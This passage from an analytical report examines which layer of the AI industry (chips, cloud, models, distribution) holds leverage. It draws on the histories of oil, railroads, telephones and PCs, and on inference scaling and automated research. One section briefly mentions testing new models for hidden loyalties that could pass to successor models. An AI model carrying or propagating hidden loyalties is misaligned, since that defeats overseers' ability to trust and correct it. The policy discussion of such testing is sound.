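Commercial disputes have had less effect. Windsurf now offers Claude again, and Cursor ended up with more OpenAI models than before. Claude's share of visits to AI websites grew over the year to October 2026, so the Fable suspension did not visibly drive people away from Anthropic either. Website visits are a poor measure of what large companies did, since they may have quietly signed a contract with a second provider. But Kim's study of model shutdowns found that small developers were also reluctant to switch.

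The difference probably comes from whether the customer expects another cut-off. Windsurf's problem ended when it lost its prospective buyer, while the court can expect American hostility for as long as it investigates Americans or their allies. Diversifying is expensive, so it makes sense mainly for customers who expect to be cut off again. European law does little for those who don't diversify. Constantin notes that the EU's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who choose to leave, but not those whose provider stops serving them.

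### Threats that nobody hears about

These cases are a biased sample because a supplier never has to carry out a threat that works, and both sides may prefer to keep it quiet. Apple's threat to Grok became public only because Apple described it in a letter to senators, which NBC News then obtained. Customers who depend completely on a supplier are probably the most likely to give in early, so the public record overrepresents customers that could resist.

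Another reason small customers are missing is that an unknown company that loses its cloud account and closes will rarely make the news. A supplier can also put pressure on a customer without cutting it off, by raising the price, limiting its requests or making it wait for the next model. Hetzscholdt points out that a small change in any of these could make a product too slow or too expensive to sell. The recovery times in the table therefore probably understate suppliers' power.

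No compute provider is publicly known to have cut off a leading developer, though there have been public threats. In May 2026 Musk wrote that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" it rents to Anthropic if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. The press release had not mentioned such a clause (Fortune, 2026). Musk later described the deal as a 180-day lease, after which either side could cancel with 90 days' notice (The Standard, *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*).

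Anthropic has since gained more time. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that, under the amended terms in Anthropic's October prospectus, neither side can give notice before January 2027 on one agreement or March 2027 on the other, so the earliest exits are in April and at the end of May. Anthropic also agreed to take much more compute, which will raise its monthly bill from $1.25 billion to about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all of it.

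In November, news came that Anthropic, the customer, might stop renting compute from SpaceX after the middle of 2027. 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026) reports that Musk said SpaceX would gladly take the compute back, but thought the opposite might happen. SpaceX would be giving up a customer that may spend as much as $120.5 billion by 2029.

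## Where did leverage settle in oil, railroads, telephones and computing?

The history of oil, railroads, telephones and computing is better evidence of which layer keeps its leverage for decades than the recent disputes between AI companies, which show only what a supplier can do to a customer within weeks. Those older industries also had layers that depended on one another, and the layer that seemed most important at first often lost its leverage to an adjacent one.

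### Oil

In the 1860s, owning wells gave little control over the American oil business. Almost anyone could lease land in Pennsylvania and drill, so the price of crude kept collapsing. John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil concentrated on refining instead. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Standard Oil Company of New Jersey v. United States* (1911) summarises the government's allegations that Standard had acquired all but three or four of Cleveland's 35 to 40 refineries by 1872 and controlled 90 per cent of the industry by 1882.

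Standard Oil needed more than refineries for leverage, since a competitor could build its own. It also paid less to ship its oil. According to Crane's *Were Standard Oil's Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?*, railroads gave it rebates and, in some years, "drawbacks", which were payments on oil that its competitors shipped. Suppose the public rate was $1 a barrel, and a railroad paid Standard 25 cents on every barrel that it or its competitors shipped. If both sides shipped equal amounts, Standard's net cost would be 50 cents a barrel and its competitors' would be $1.

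Economists still disagree about why the railroads agreed to this. Klein (2012), in *The “Hub-and-Spoke” Conspiracy that Created the Standard Oil Monopoly*, describes a rival view that the railroads were only sharing what they saved by carrying Standard's large shipments. That could explain rebates, but it poorly explains drawbacks, because Standard did nothing to make a competitor's barrel cheaper to carry. Granitz and Klein (1996), in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"*, argue that the railroads wanted to stop undercutting one another. Standard moved its shipments among them to keep each railroad's share at the agreed level, and in return they helped it acquire other refineries. If so, Standard's power in refining came from transport. The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* disputes a different charge, that Standard bankrupted competitors by selling below cost, and the evidence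 for that charge seems weak.

Standard then took over the pipelines, first the lines that gathered oil from the wells and later the trunk lines to the coast (Priest, 2012, *Rethinking the Economic Basis of the Standard Oil Refining Monopoly*). It refused to carry oil unless the owner sold it to Standard, largely on Standard's terms. In this way, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *United States v. Ohio Oil Company* (1914), Standard "made itself master of the fields without the necessity of owning them".

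The law was slow to limit Standard Oil's power. Ohio's supreme court declared the Standard Oil trust void in 1892. The government alleged that Standard responded by transferring its shares in 64 companies to 20 others that it also controlled. In 1906 Congress made interstate oil pipelines common carriers, which must serve everyone on equal terms. Standard rearranged its lines so that the common-carrier sections ended in insignificant places where only Standard had a market or equipment. In 1911 the Supreme Court ordered the parent company to distribute its shares in the subsidiaries to its own shareholders. The separated companies therefore had the same owners, who had little reason to make them compete. New oil fields in Texas and elsewhere had already weakened Standard's control by letting companies such as Gulf grow outside its network.

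By the mid-1950s seven large companies, three of them descended from Standard Oil, had almost 90 per cent of oil production and sales in the western world outside the United States, according to Equinor Industriminne's *An active state*. They had the engineers, tankers, refineries and customers, so a country with only the oil underground seemed to need the companies more than they needed it. When Iran nationalised its oil in 1951, the companies boycotted it and pumped more elsewhere. Two years later Britain and the United States helped to overthrow Iran's prime minister.

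The same move worked twenty years later, because demand had grown, the United States had run out of spare capacity, and buyers could no longer replace a big exporter. In 1970 Libya put pressure first on Occidental, an American company that had little oil anywhere else, and Occidental gave in. International companies owned 94 per cent of world oil production in 1970 but only 41 per cent in 1981, according to MERIP's *OPEC's Decade* (1984). *Nationalizing Oil in the 1970s* concludes that economic power in oil came mainly from sovereign control of reserves, rather than from private control of technology, management and capital. But high prices also paid for new fields in the North Sea and Alaska and led consumers to use less oil. The price collapsed in 1986, and the exporting states lost much of their leverage even though they still owned their oil.

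### Railroads

A railroad's leverage depended heavily on how much competition it faced on a route. Many farm towns had only one line, while several ran between Chicago and the Atlantic coast. Railroads often charged more for a short trip from a town with no alternative than for a longer trip over the same track to a city with competing lines. Large shippers could play the competing railroads off against one another, as Standard Oil did.

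The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required railroads to charge reasonable rates, banned secret favours and restricted charging more for a shorter trip than a longer one. It also created a commission to enforce these rules, but in 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the commission could not set rates. In 1906 Congress gave it that power and barred railroads from carrying most goods they produced themselves. Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, thinks the constraints became effective only around then.

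Even before that, the owners of the track had trouble making money from it. Construction spending peaked in the early 1870s at $400 million a year, nearly 5 per cent of American output, according to Fortune (2026). Many lines then went bankrupt. According to an interview by Thompson, the railroads created modern political lobbying and largely bought Congress, but this influence did not make them financially secure. Zuckerman, in *AI’s railroad to corruption*, fears that the power of today's hyperscalers could revive that kind of politics.

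The financiers who reorganised the bankrupt railroads did better than the builders. By the early 1900s seven groups controlled two-thirds of American track, according to Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. They kept much of their leverage until trucks and highways gave shippers another way to move goods.

Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the US telecoms regulator, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a railroad-style bust in AI could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The railroad busts at least left track that farmers could use for decades. Kshirsagar puts the useful life of an AI chip at one to three years, so a newcomer could not build much of a business on a bankrupt company's processors. That may be too pessimistic, since the big cloud companies' accounts assume five or six years. A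 buyer with plenty of cash would also get grid connections, buildings and customers, which last longer than the chips. An AI bust could therefore consolidate the industry as the railroad busts did, but leave less cheap infrastructure behind.

### Telephones and cables

AT&T's first advantage was Alexander Graham Bell's patents. They expired in 1893 and 1894, and by 1907 independent companies had about half of America's telephones. But AT&T also had the best long-distance network and refused to connect most of its competitors to it. An independent could match AT&T's local calls, but a merchant who needed to reach another city had to choose AT&T or pay for two telephones.

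In 1913, under threat of an antitrust case, AT&T promised to let independent telephone companies use its long-distance lines. It also agreed to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union and to stop buying competing companies without approval. The settlement ended AT&T's refusal to connect independents but probably helped it keep its monopoly. Independents no longer had much reason to build a long-distance network of their own, and AT&T did not have to connect local calls to a competitor in the same town. In 1921 Congress made telephone mergers easier again.

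By the 1970s microwave radio had made long-distance networks much cheaper to build. A new company, MCI, could carry calls between cities, but it needed AT&T's local wires to reach its customers' homes. Local lines had replaced long-distance lines as the scarce part of the network. The government sued AT&T in 1974, and under a settlement AT&T gave up its local companies in 1984 but kept its long-distance business, where it now had competitors.

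The Telecommunications Act of 1996 then let local, long-distance and cable companies into one another's markets. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* calls this an inspired bet on competition at the time. But a wave of mergers followed, and in 2005 SBC, one of the local companies AT&T had given up, bought AT&T and took its name.

Submarine telegraph cables gave Britain a different kind of power, the ability to disrupt and intercept an enemy's communications. In the 1890s British companies owned about two-thirds of the world's cables and 24 of its 30 cable ships. They had laid most of these cables to make money from merchants and governments. When war began in August 1914, a British ship cut Germany's cables in the English Channel within hours. German messages then had to travel by radio, which Britain could intercept, or over neutral countries' lines, some of which passed through Britain.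 In January 1917 Germany's foreign minister used an American diplomatic line to propose an alliance with Mexico against the United States. British codebreakers read the message, and its publication helped bring the United States into the war.

Britain used one network both to cut off an enemy and to spy on it, the two effects that Farrell and Newman describe. The cable companies could not have done this alone because they had no navy or codebreakers. Long-distance radio and other countries' cables gradually reduced Britain's advantage after the war.

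### The personal computer

IBM dominated computing when it launched its personal computer in 1981, and most people expected it to dominate personal computers too. To finish the machine in about a year, it bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft. IBM saw the risk of relying on one supplier for the processor and insisted that Intel let other companies make it, but it let Microsoft keep the right to sell the operating system to other computer makers.

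IBM's remaining protection against copying was a small program that started the machine. Compaq legally wrote its own version and began selling a compatible computer in 1983, and others soon followed. Customers could now buy from IBM's competitors, but any computer that ran the same software needed Microsoft's operating system and an Intel-compatible processor. In 1985, Intel stopped letting most other companies make its newest processor, which removed most of IBM's protection against depending on Intel. IBM tried to regain control in 1987 with a proprietary design, but other manufacturers kept to the old standard. IBM sold its PC business to Lenovo in 2005.

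Microsoft excluded rivals mainly to protect its position. In the 1990s it feared that programs would run inside Netscape's web browser, making the choice of operating system less important, so it made computer manufacturers favour its own browser. An appeals court ruled in 2001 that Microsoft had illegally maintained a monopoly, but overturned an order to break up the company. The eventual settlement required Microsoft to share technical information and restricted its retaliation against manufacturers.

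Windows remained dominant on PCs, but many new users and programmers went to smartphones. Intel turned down the chance to make the first iPhone's processor. Apple and Google controlled the new operating systems and app stores, so they decided which apps most phone users could easily get. They still do in most countries, though European law now requires them to allow competing app stores.

### Three theories

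David Teece's 1986 article *Profiting from Technological Innovation* explains why inventors often fail to profit from their inventions. An innovator can keep the profits if the invention is hard to copy. Otherwise, the profits tend to go to whoever owns the complementary assets that the invention needs and that competitors cannot easily obtain, such as factories, distribution or compatible products. This explanation fits IBM's PC very well. It also fits oil, which many companies could refine but few could ship cheaply.

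Under Teece's theory, AI developers' position depends on how quickly others can match their models. A six-month lead gives them something to sell, but if it shrank to a few weeks, the owners of compute and distribution would be better placed to take the profits. However, the theory is about who profits, and a company can take most of an industry's profits without controlling how anyone votes.

Clayton Christensen and Michael Raynor argued more broadly in their 2003 book *The Innovator's Solution* that when products at one layer become interchangeable, the chance to earn high profits usually moves to a neighbouring layer. PC makers' profits shrank as their machines became alike, while Intel and Microsoft prospered. A company can encourage this shift by making its neighbour's product cheap, as Meta hoped to do when it published its models.

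A fairer way to test the scarce-layer claim is to estimate beforehand how long a replacement would take, because in hindsight it is easy to call whichever layer made money the scarce one. By that test, Iran's oil was replaceable in 1951 but a major exporter's was not in 1973, which matches what happened. Railroads are a harder case because a town's only railroad was certainly scarce, yet its owners could still go bankrupt if they had borrowed too much to build it. In August 2026 the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission saw AI's greatest competition risks in chips, power and construction, and called rivalry among developers of language models "pretty ferocious", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). If he is right, the scarce-layer claim implies that compute suppliers have the most leverage for now.

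*A Primer on Foreclosure*, a 2007 survey by the economists Patrick Rey and Jean Tirole, explains why the owner of a bottleneck might refuse to supply some buyers. If it deals with each buyer in secret, then after selling to one company it is tempted to sell more to that company's competitors, which lowers the final price. Buyers expect this and pay less from the start, so the owner can't collect the whole monopoly profit just by charging enough for its input, as an older argument held it could.

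Suppose the final product sells at a price of 12 minus the total quantity, and nobody has any other costs. A monopolist would sell 6 units at a price of 6 and earn 36. With secret deals, the companies the owner supplies end up competing as follows:

| Companies supplied | Total quantity | Price | Owner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 10 | 10.9 | 1.1 | 11.9 |

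The owner can get back to 36 by supplying only one company, which may be its own subsidiary. This could help explain why Standard insisted on owning the oil it carried. It explains Intel and Microsoft less well, since they prospered by selling to almost every PC maker.

Rey and Tirole also point out that a rule against favouring particular buyers can backfire, because it may help the owner resist cutting prices in secret. Railroads supported a 1903 law against the rebates that large shippers had been extracting from them. Requiring cloud companies to offer every developer the same terms might similarly protect small developers from exclusion but keep the price of compute high.

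### Where the comparison with AI fails

Kshirsagar argues that railroads, power companies and telephone companies could not capture most of the wealth they made possible. They usually charged for the amount carried or used, eventually at regulated rates. They had little idea which customers' businesses were most profitable and found it hard to enter those businesses. A hyperscaler, by contrast, can see which AI applications are growing, faces no limit on its rates and may already sell competing software. Kshirsagar treats developers as subordinate partners of the cloud companies, but that no longer describes Anthropic well because it now spreads its work over several of them.

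A bigger difference is that the product itself can help its owner get around a chokepoint. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) classify generative AI as both a general-purpose technology and an invention that improves the process of invention, like the compound microscope. Unlike a microscope, a model can do some of the research itself. It can help its owner move software to a competitor's chips or design new ones, whereas oil could not help a refiner design a way around Standard's pipelines. Whoever has the best model may therefore be able to weaken a chokepoint that others have to accept.

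AI can also persuade people, which a telephone network never did. AT&T carried conversations but took no part in them, and the railroads had to hire lobbyists to make their case. A company that provides an assistant can influence what it tells each user about a strike, a regulator or an election. If the assistant can also send messages, buy things and run software, the company may be able to use it to act in a dispute as well as to argue its side.

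Legal remedies were slow even for much simpler products. Nearly two decades passed between the first federal railroad law and effective rate control, and about seven decades between AT&T's promise to connect its competitors and its break-up. AEI's *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* (2026) includes a proposal for a permanent expert commission for AI, modelled partly on the telecoms regulator. Such a commission could at least act without waiting for a new law each time. But Standard, AT&T and wartime Britain all needed thousands of people to run their networks, and any of those people could refuse an order or talk to investigators. AI could weaken that check on a company by replacing those people, just as Forethought argues it could weaken the check on coup leaders.

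## How do inference compute and automated AI research move leverage?

AI can replace the people who might refuse an order only if there are enough chips to run it. A company with the weights of a brilliant model but only one server has the equivalent of a few brilliant employees, whereas a million chips would give it a large workforce. This gives data-centre owners a source of power besides the threat to cut customers off. But AI that does AI research could favour developers, because better software gets more work out of each chip.

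### More computation for each answer

Until 2024 developers improved their models mainly by training larger ones on more data. They can also improve a trained model's answers by letting it use more computation on each one, which researchers call inference-time scaling. The model can reason at length before replying, make many attempts and keep the best, or split a job among copies of itself. ARC Prize, which tests models on grid puzzles, reported in December 2024 that an early version of OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7 per cent of the puzzles, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation.

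The same weights are therefore worth more to an owner with more chips. The number of copies that can work at once is:

copies = available compute ÷ compute per copy

Suppose each copy of a model needs eight chips to do a hard task. A company with a million chips can run 125,000 copies. A rival with the same weights and 7 per cent of the chips can run 8,750. If a job takes a million hours of one copy's work, the company finishes in eight hours and the rival needs almost five days. The rival could catch up if it found a way to run each copy on about half a chip. If it instead doubled the computation behind each answer, it could run only 4,375 copies.

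The example assumes the work can be split into independent parts. Thousands of copies can search different programs for flaws, but they help much less with a plan in which each step depends on the one before.

Eight chips per copy is also a demanding case, since many users normally share a chip. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives Nvidia's own figures for agents, models that carry out long tasks. One GB300 chip can run 57.5 agents at once and the older H200 can run 1.4, a 41-fold difference, though their raw speeds differ only about 2.5-fold. Agents have to keep a long record of their work in memory, so memory and the links between chips matter as well as speed. Nvidia presumably chose a test that favors its newest product, but the number of chips, or even their total speed, can still be a poor guide to how many copies they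 can run.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

The 7 per cent in the example comes from two real data centres. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) compared Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. They estimated Horinger's power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

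By one estimate, Horinger's chips could do the work of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, and Colossus 2 has about 14 times that capacity. The estimate for Horinger has a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, so it could have anywhere from about 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. At eight H100s per copy, Horinger could run about 10,000 copies and Colossus 2 about 142,000. The gap in copies could be wider than the gap in raw speed if Huawei's chips handle long tasks as poorly as Nvidia's older ones do.

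Horinger and Colossus 2 are only one site in each country, and Cottier and Bye think that two other Chinese data centres probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. China is unlikely to close that gap with its own chips soon. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei's total output of compute is roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, still far below what Colossus 2 has now.

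TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at its own site in Inner Mongolia for inference, and has no current plans to train on them. Under the assumptions Epoch used in its projection for Horinger, the chips would equal about 78,000 H100s, almost as much compute as Horinger itself. A developer that publishes its weights evidently still needs a great many chips to serve its own users.

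### What weights are worth without chips

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that rapid growth in the computation behind each answer would make open-weight models less important, and would make protecting closed models from theft less important too. In the example, someone who downloads or steals the weights gets the model but not the million chips. By October, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Ord had softened this claim to "somewhat lower" importance.

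The weaker version of the claim is more convincing, because many harmful uses need only a few copies of a model. GLM-5.3 built its attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each, which a criminal can afford without owning a data centre. A government that wanted to replace its civil service with stolen copies would need far more compute and would have trouble hiding it.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of the rest serves open-weight models, so a business that uses published weights can choose among many hosts. However, a rival developer would struggle to assemble a million chips from those hosts.

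Ord also expected the first human-level models to have less impact than people assumed. If each copy needed 100 times as much compute as in the example, the owner of a million chips could run only 1,250 copies, and human workers might be cheaper. Governments would find it harder to regulate AI by the size of training runs, since a model trained below the threshold could become much more capable by using more compute after training.

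He also expected less need for power-hungry data centres. A large training run works best with its chips close together, whereas inference can be spread across many sites. So compute as a whole becomes more valuable, but the owner of any one data centre may not gain much. Officials would also find many small sites harder to monitor than one large one.

### More agents than workers

Inference capacity is growing faster than raw computing power. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimated that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold. An average unit of compute could therefore run almost 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. Whoever gets new chips first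 gains more than the raw compute figures suggest, which gives Nvidia more leverage when it decides whose orders to fill.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, applied the copies formula to global chip production. They estimated how many chips manufacturers could make from 2025 to 2027, given the supply of high-bandwidth memory, and multiplied by the number of agents per chip. Running today's best models nonstop, those chips could supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Because an agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, this equals roughly 33 million to 167 million agents. The same chips could run 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much cheaper model.

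The choice of model thus changes the number of copies by a factor of at least 11, nearly as much as the gap between Horinger and Colossus 2. A country with few chips could run as many agents as its rival if it accepted weaker ones. Weaker agents might be good enough to sort tax returns but not to find a flaw that the rival's best model has missed.

Data-centre owners earn more from inference demand and automated AI research only if compute stays scarce. Epoch AI expected a shortage in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, especially for agents with long tasks. Users willing to pay would face higher prices for the best models, and everyday users would move to smaller ones. Li and Bye also consider the opposite outcome, a glut of agents without enough paying work. Data-centre owners would then have to compete for tenants, however many agents their chips could run.

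### When AI does the research

Developers also make progress by finding algorithms that need less computation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, efficiency grew 2.8-fold each year, slightly faster than chip sales have grown recently.

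Suppose automated AI researchers tripled the pace of algorithmic progress at one company. Its algorithms would become about 23 times as efficient each year. If the gains applied equally to running models, a company with a fourteenth of its rival's chips could run as many copies of its model as the rival in about 15 months, even if the rival kept improving at the old pace. If AI improves algorithms faster than hardware grows, a company with the best software can make up for a large shortage of chips.

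The gains could also compound, because more efficient software lets a developer run more automated researchers on the same chips, and they can make the software more efficient again. Whether this loop speeds up depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Economists describe this with r, the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

If r is 1.2, each doubling of total research takes about 13 per cent less time than the one before, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, used a central estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. It gave about a 60 per cent chance that full automation of AI research would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, and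 about a 20 per cent chance that it would fit in more than ten.

With such acceleration, a company that automated its research two months early might move further ahead every week. That could give it the long exclusive lead a developer would need to seize power. But the range for r includes values at which the loop fades, and the calculation depends on an assumption about how much progress researchers can make without more chips.

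### Do experiments hold research back?

An idea for a better algorithm is of little use until someone tests it, and tests need compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Other laboratories show a similar pattern. A million AI researchers sharing those chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

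Economists model this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Let L be research labour and K the compute for experiments, both measured relative to their starting levels. If the two inputs matter equally at first, the speed of research is:

speed = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

If compute stays fixed and labour grows, the formula gives very different results depending on σ:

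| Elasticity (σ) | Speed-up from 1,000 times the labour | Most that any amount of labour could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | None | None |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 4.9 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 32 times | No limit |
| 2.58 | About 330 times | No limit |

Studies of ordinary industries usually find values below 1, which would limit the speed-up to a few times or perhaps a few dozen times. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson doubts that these studies are a good guide to AI research. They mostly measure small changes in the number of ordinary workers, whereas abundant and very capable AI could redesign research to need less compute. It could choose experiments better, catch errors before running them, and learn more from small models. Davidson also notes that algorithms have kept improving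 even though training runs have grown so large that laboratories can run fewer experiments near full scale.

Small experiments may not be a good substitute, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) traces most past efficiency gains to a few changes whose benefits grew with model size. A researcher who tested such a change only on a small model might have concluded that it was barely worth adopting.

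*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. One model of how research works gives a value of 2.58. A second model, which assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, gives a value of about zero. The same data therefore support both the bottom row of the table and the top row, and with only four companies it is hard to tell which model is right.

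Automated research could matter even if a bottleneck slows it. With even a fivefold speed-up, the compute needed for a given result would halve about every seven weeks. But if labour is plentiful and research is limited only by the compute available for experiments, each extra chip becomes more valuable, and part of the developer's gain goes to whoever supplies the chips.

### How far the laboratories had got in 2026

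In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that models had gone in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He runs Anthropic, so he can see this directly at one of them. In Epoch's 8 October newsletter, Stewart described OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as soaring.

However, code is only part of research. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee. So far the evidence is consistent with AI having made coding cheap while people still choose most of the experiments.

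Patel argued in August that laboratories were also moving compute from serving customers to their own research, as the prospect of AI that improves itself drew nearer. According to 许's summary of his reasoning in *SemiAnalysis创始人：到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, laboratories expect a much higher return from building the next model than from selling more answers, so most of their new compute goes to internal work.

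Other figures suggest the opposite, or at least that the shift is recent. Epoch estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) puts inference at roughly two-thirds of all AI compute, up from a third in 2023. That estimate comes from an investor in the industry and covers many companies besides the leading laboratories. It also doesn't rule out Patel's claim, because AI researchers in a laboratory use inference too.

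A developer can't move all its compute to research, because customers pay for the chips. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But any large shift toward research would make public products a worse guide to what a developer can do. It would also leave less capacity for the businesses and agencies that depend on the developer's models.

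### Waiting before using a new model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a legal requirement that developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research new capabilities.

Requiring a developer to wait before using a new model for AI research gives testers time to look for hidden loyalties before the model can pass them on to the models it helps build. The wait slows research less than its length suggests, because the developer can keep using its older models. The developer loses little if those are nearly as good, but it is most tempted to skip the wait when the new model is far better.

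Cheating would also be hard to detect, because a cloud company could not easily tell safety tests from work on the next model. An enforceable rule would probably need inspectors with access to the developer's internal records, and Amodei's plan does include outside evaluators inside the laboratories.

The rule would have to bind close competitors too. OpenAI roughly matched Fable 5.2 in just over a week, so a company could easily fall behind if it were the only one to wait 60 days. A government that imposed the same wait on every developer in its territory would largely preserve their ranking and gain some control over how fast they all advanced.

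### Which conditions favour whom

Heavier use of inference favours compute owners when the work needs many copies of a model, chips are scarce and customers cannot switch to a cheaper model. It favours a developer that already has long contracts for chips, or that needs much less compute per copy than its competitors. Halving the compute per copy lets a developer run twice as many copies, just as renting twice as many data centres would, but compute owners cannot take the efficiency gain away.

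States gain leverage when they control where chips go. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Together, those chips would have about 37 times Horinger's raw speed. An official who grants or refuses export licences can change the ratio of copies more than years of Chinese construction could.

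Automated research favours developers if good ideas can largely replace experiments and the ideas stay secret. A lead stops compounding once researchers change jobs, a competitor works out the method or someone publishes a model that uses it. If experiments limit progress, the advantage goes to the laboratory with the most chips and to its suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic had 1.2 million. That difference would not by itself let OpenAI pull far ahead of Anthropic.

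Whether AI research depends more on experiments or on ideas also determines how much of its lead over China the United States would lose by making its developers wait. Patel says China gets less than 10 per cent of new compute, though he thinks its laboratories need less. If research depends on experiments, that shortage gives American officials time to impose a wait. If it depends mostly on ideas, a Chinese laboratory that automated its research during the wait could catch up despite having far fewer chips.

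## What changes when one company owns chips, cloud, models and distribution?

A company that owns both data centres and a frontier model benefits whether AI research turns out to depend more on chips or on ideas. A full-stack company owns chips, cloud, frontier models and consumer distribution. TechTalks considers Google the only company established in all four layers, though Elon Musk's SpaceX has assembled something similar through mergers. Which layer has leverage matters much less inside such a company, but it still matters for anything the company has to buy.

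### Google and SpaceX, layer by layer

Google designs its own TPU chips and runs them in its own cloud, where it trains and serves Gemini. Ramzanali and Thayer, two policy experts who have filed a court brief against Google, write that someone reading an AI answer in Google Search may be using Google's browser on a Google phone, connected through a Google router to Google's broadband. By May 2026, more than 43 per cent of Google searches returned an AI answer. According to Fortune (2025), Google often keeps the data from its search index, Android phones and YouTube for itself.

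Even so, Google relies on TSMC to manufacture its TPUs and on outside companies for memory. Its own chips and cloud evidently don't provide all the compute it wants, because it also agreed to rent from SpaceX. According to Huxiu's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026), Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia chips and related equipment. That is roughly $8,400 per chip each month, or $30 billion in total.

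SpaceX got its AI business by buying xAI in February 2026, less than a year after xAI bought the social network X. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of its stock market filing, describes X as a "distribution and data engine" for its AI. SpaceX also has the Colossus data centres, the Grok models, the Cursor coding tool (now Grok Build) and Starlink, which sells internet access by satellite.

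Its weakest layer is chips, which it buys mainly from Nvidia. The long-term goal of its Terafab project is to produce a terawatt of compute hardware each year, more than 30 times the capacity Patel expected the whole world to add in 2026. Terafab therefore shows the company's ambition more than its independence from chip suppliers.

Other companies have most of the layers but lack an important one:

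| Company | AI chips | Data centres | Models | Route to users | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU | Own cloud | Gemini | Search, Android, Chrome | Chip manufacturing |
| SpaceX | Planned | Colossus | Grok | X, Grok Build, Starlink | Chips, a leading model |
| Microsoft | Maia | Own cloud | MAI, and OpenAI's under licence | Windows, Microsoft 365 | A leading model of its own |
| Amazon | Trainium | Own cloud | Nova | Online shop, Alexa | A leading model of its own |
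| Meta | MTIA | Own, mainly for itself | Muse | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp | Enough chips, a phone system |
| OpenAI | Jalapeño, due by the end of 2026 | Mostly rented | GPT | ChatGPT | Compute |
| Huawei | Ascend | Own cloud | Pangu | Phones, HarmonyOS | Advanced chip manufacturing, a leading model |

TSMC makes the main AI chips that all six American companies use. Huawei has gone furthest towards doing without American suppliers, because the United States forced it to. It has a product at every level from processor to phone, but SMIC's limited ability to make advanced chips holds all of them back.

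### What integration makes possible

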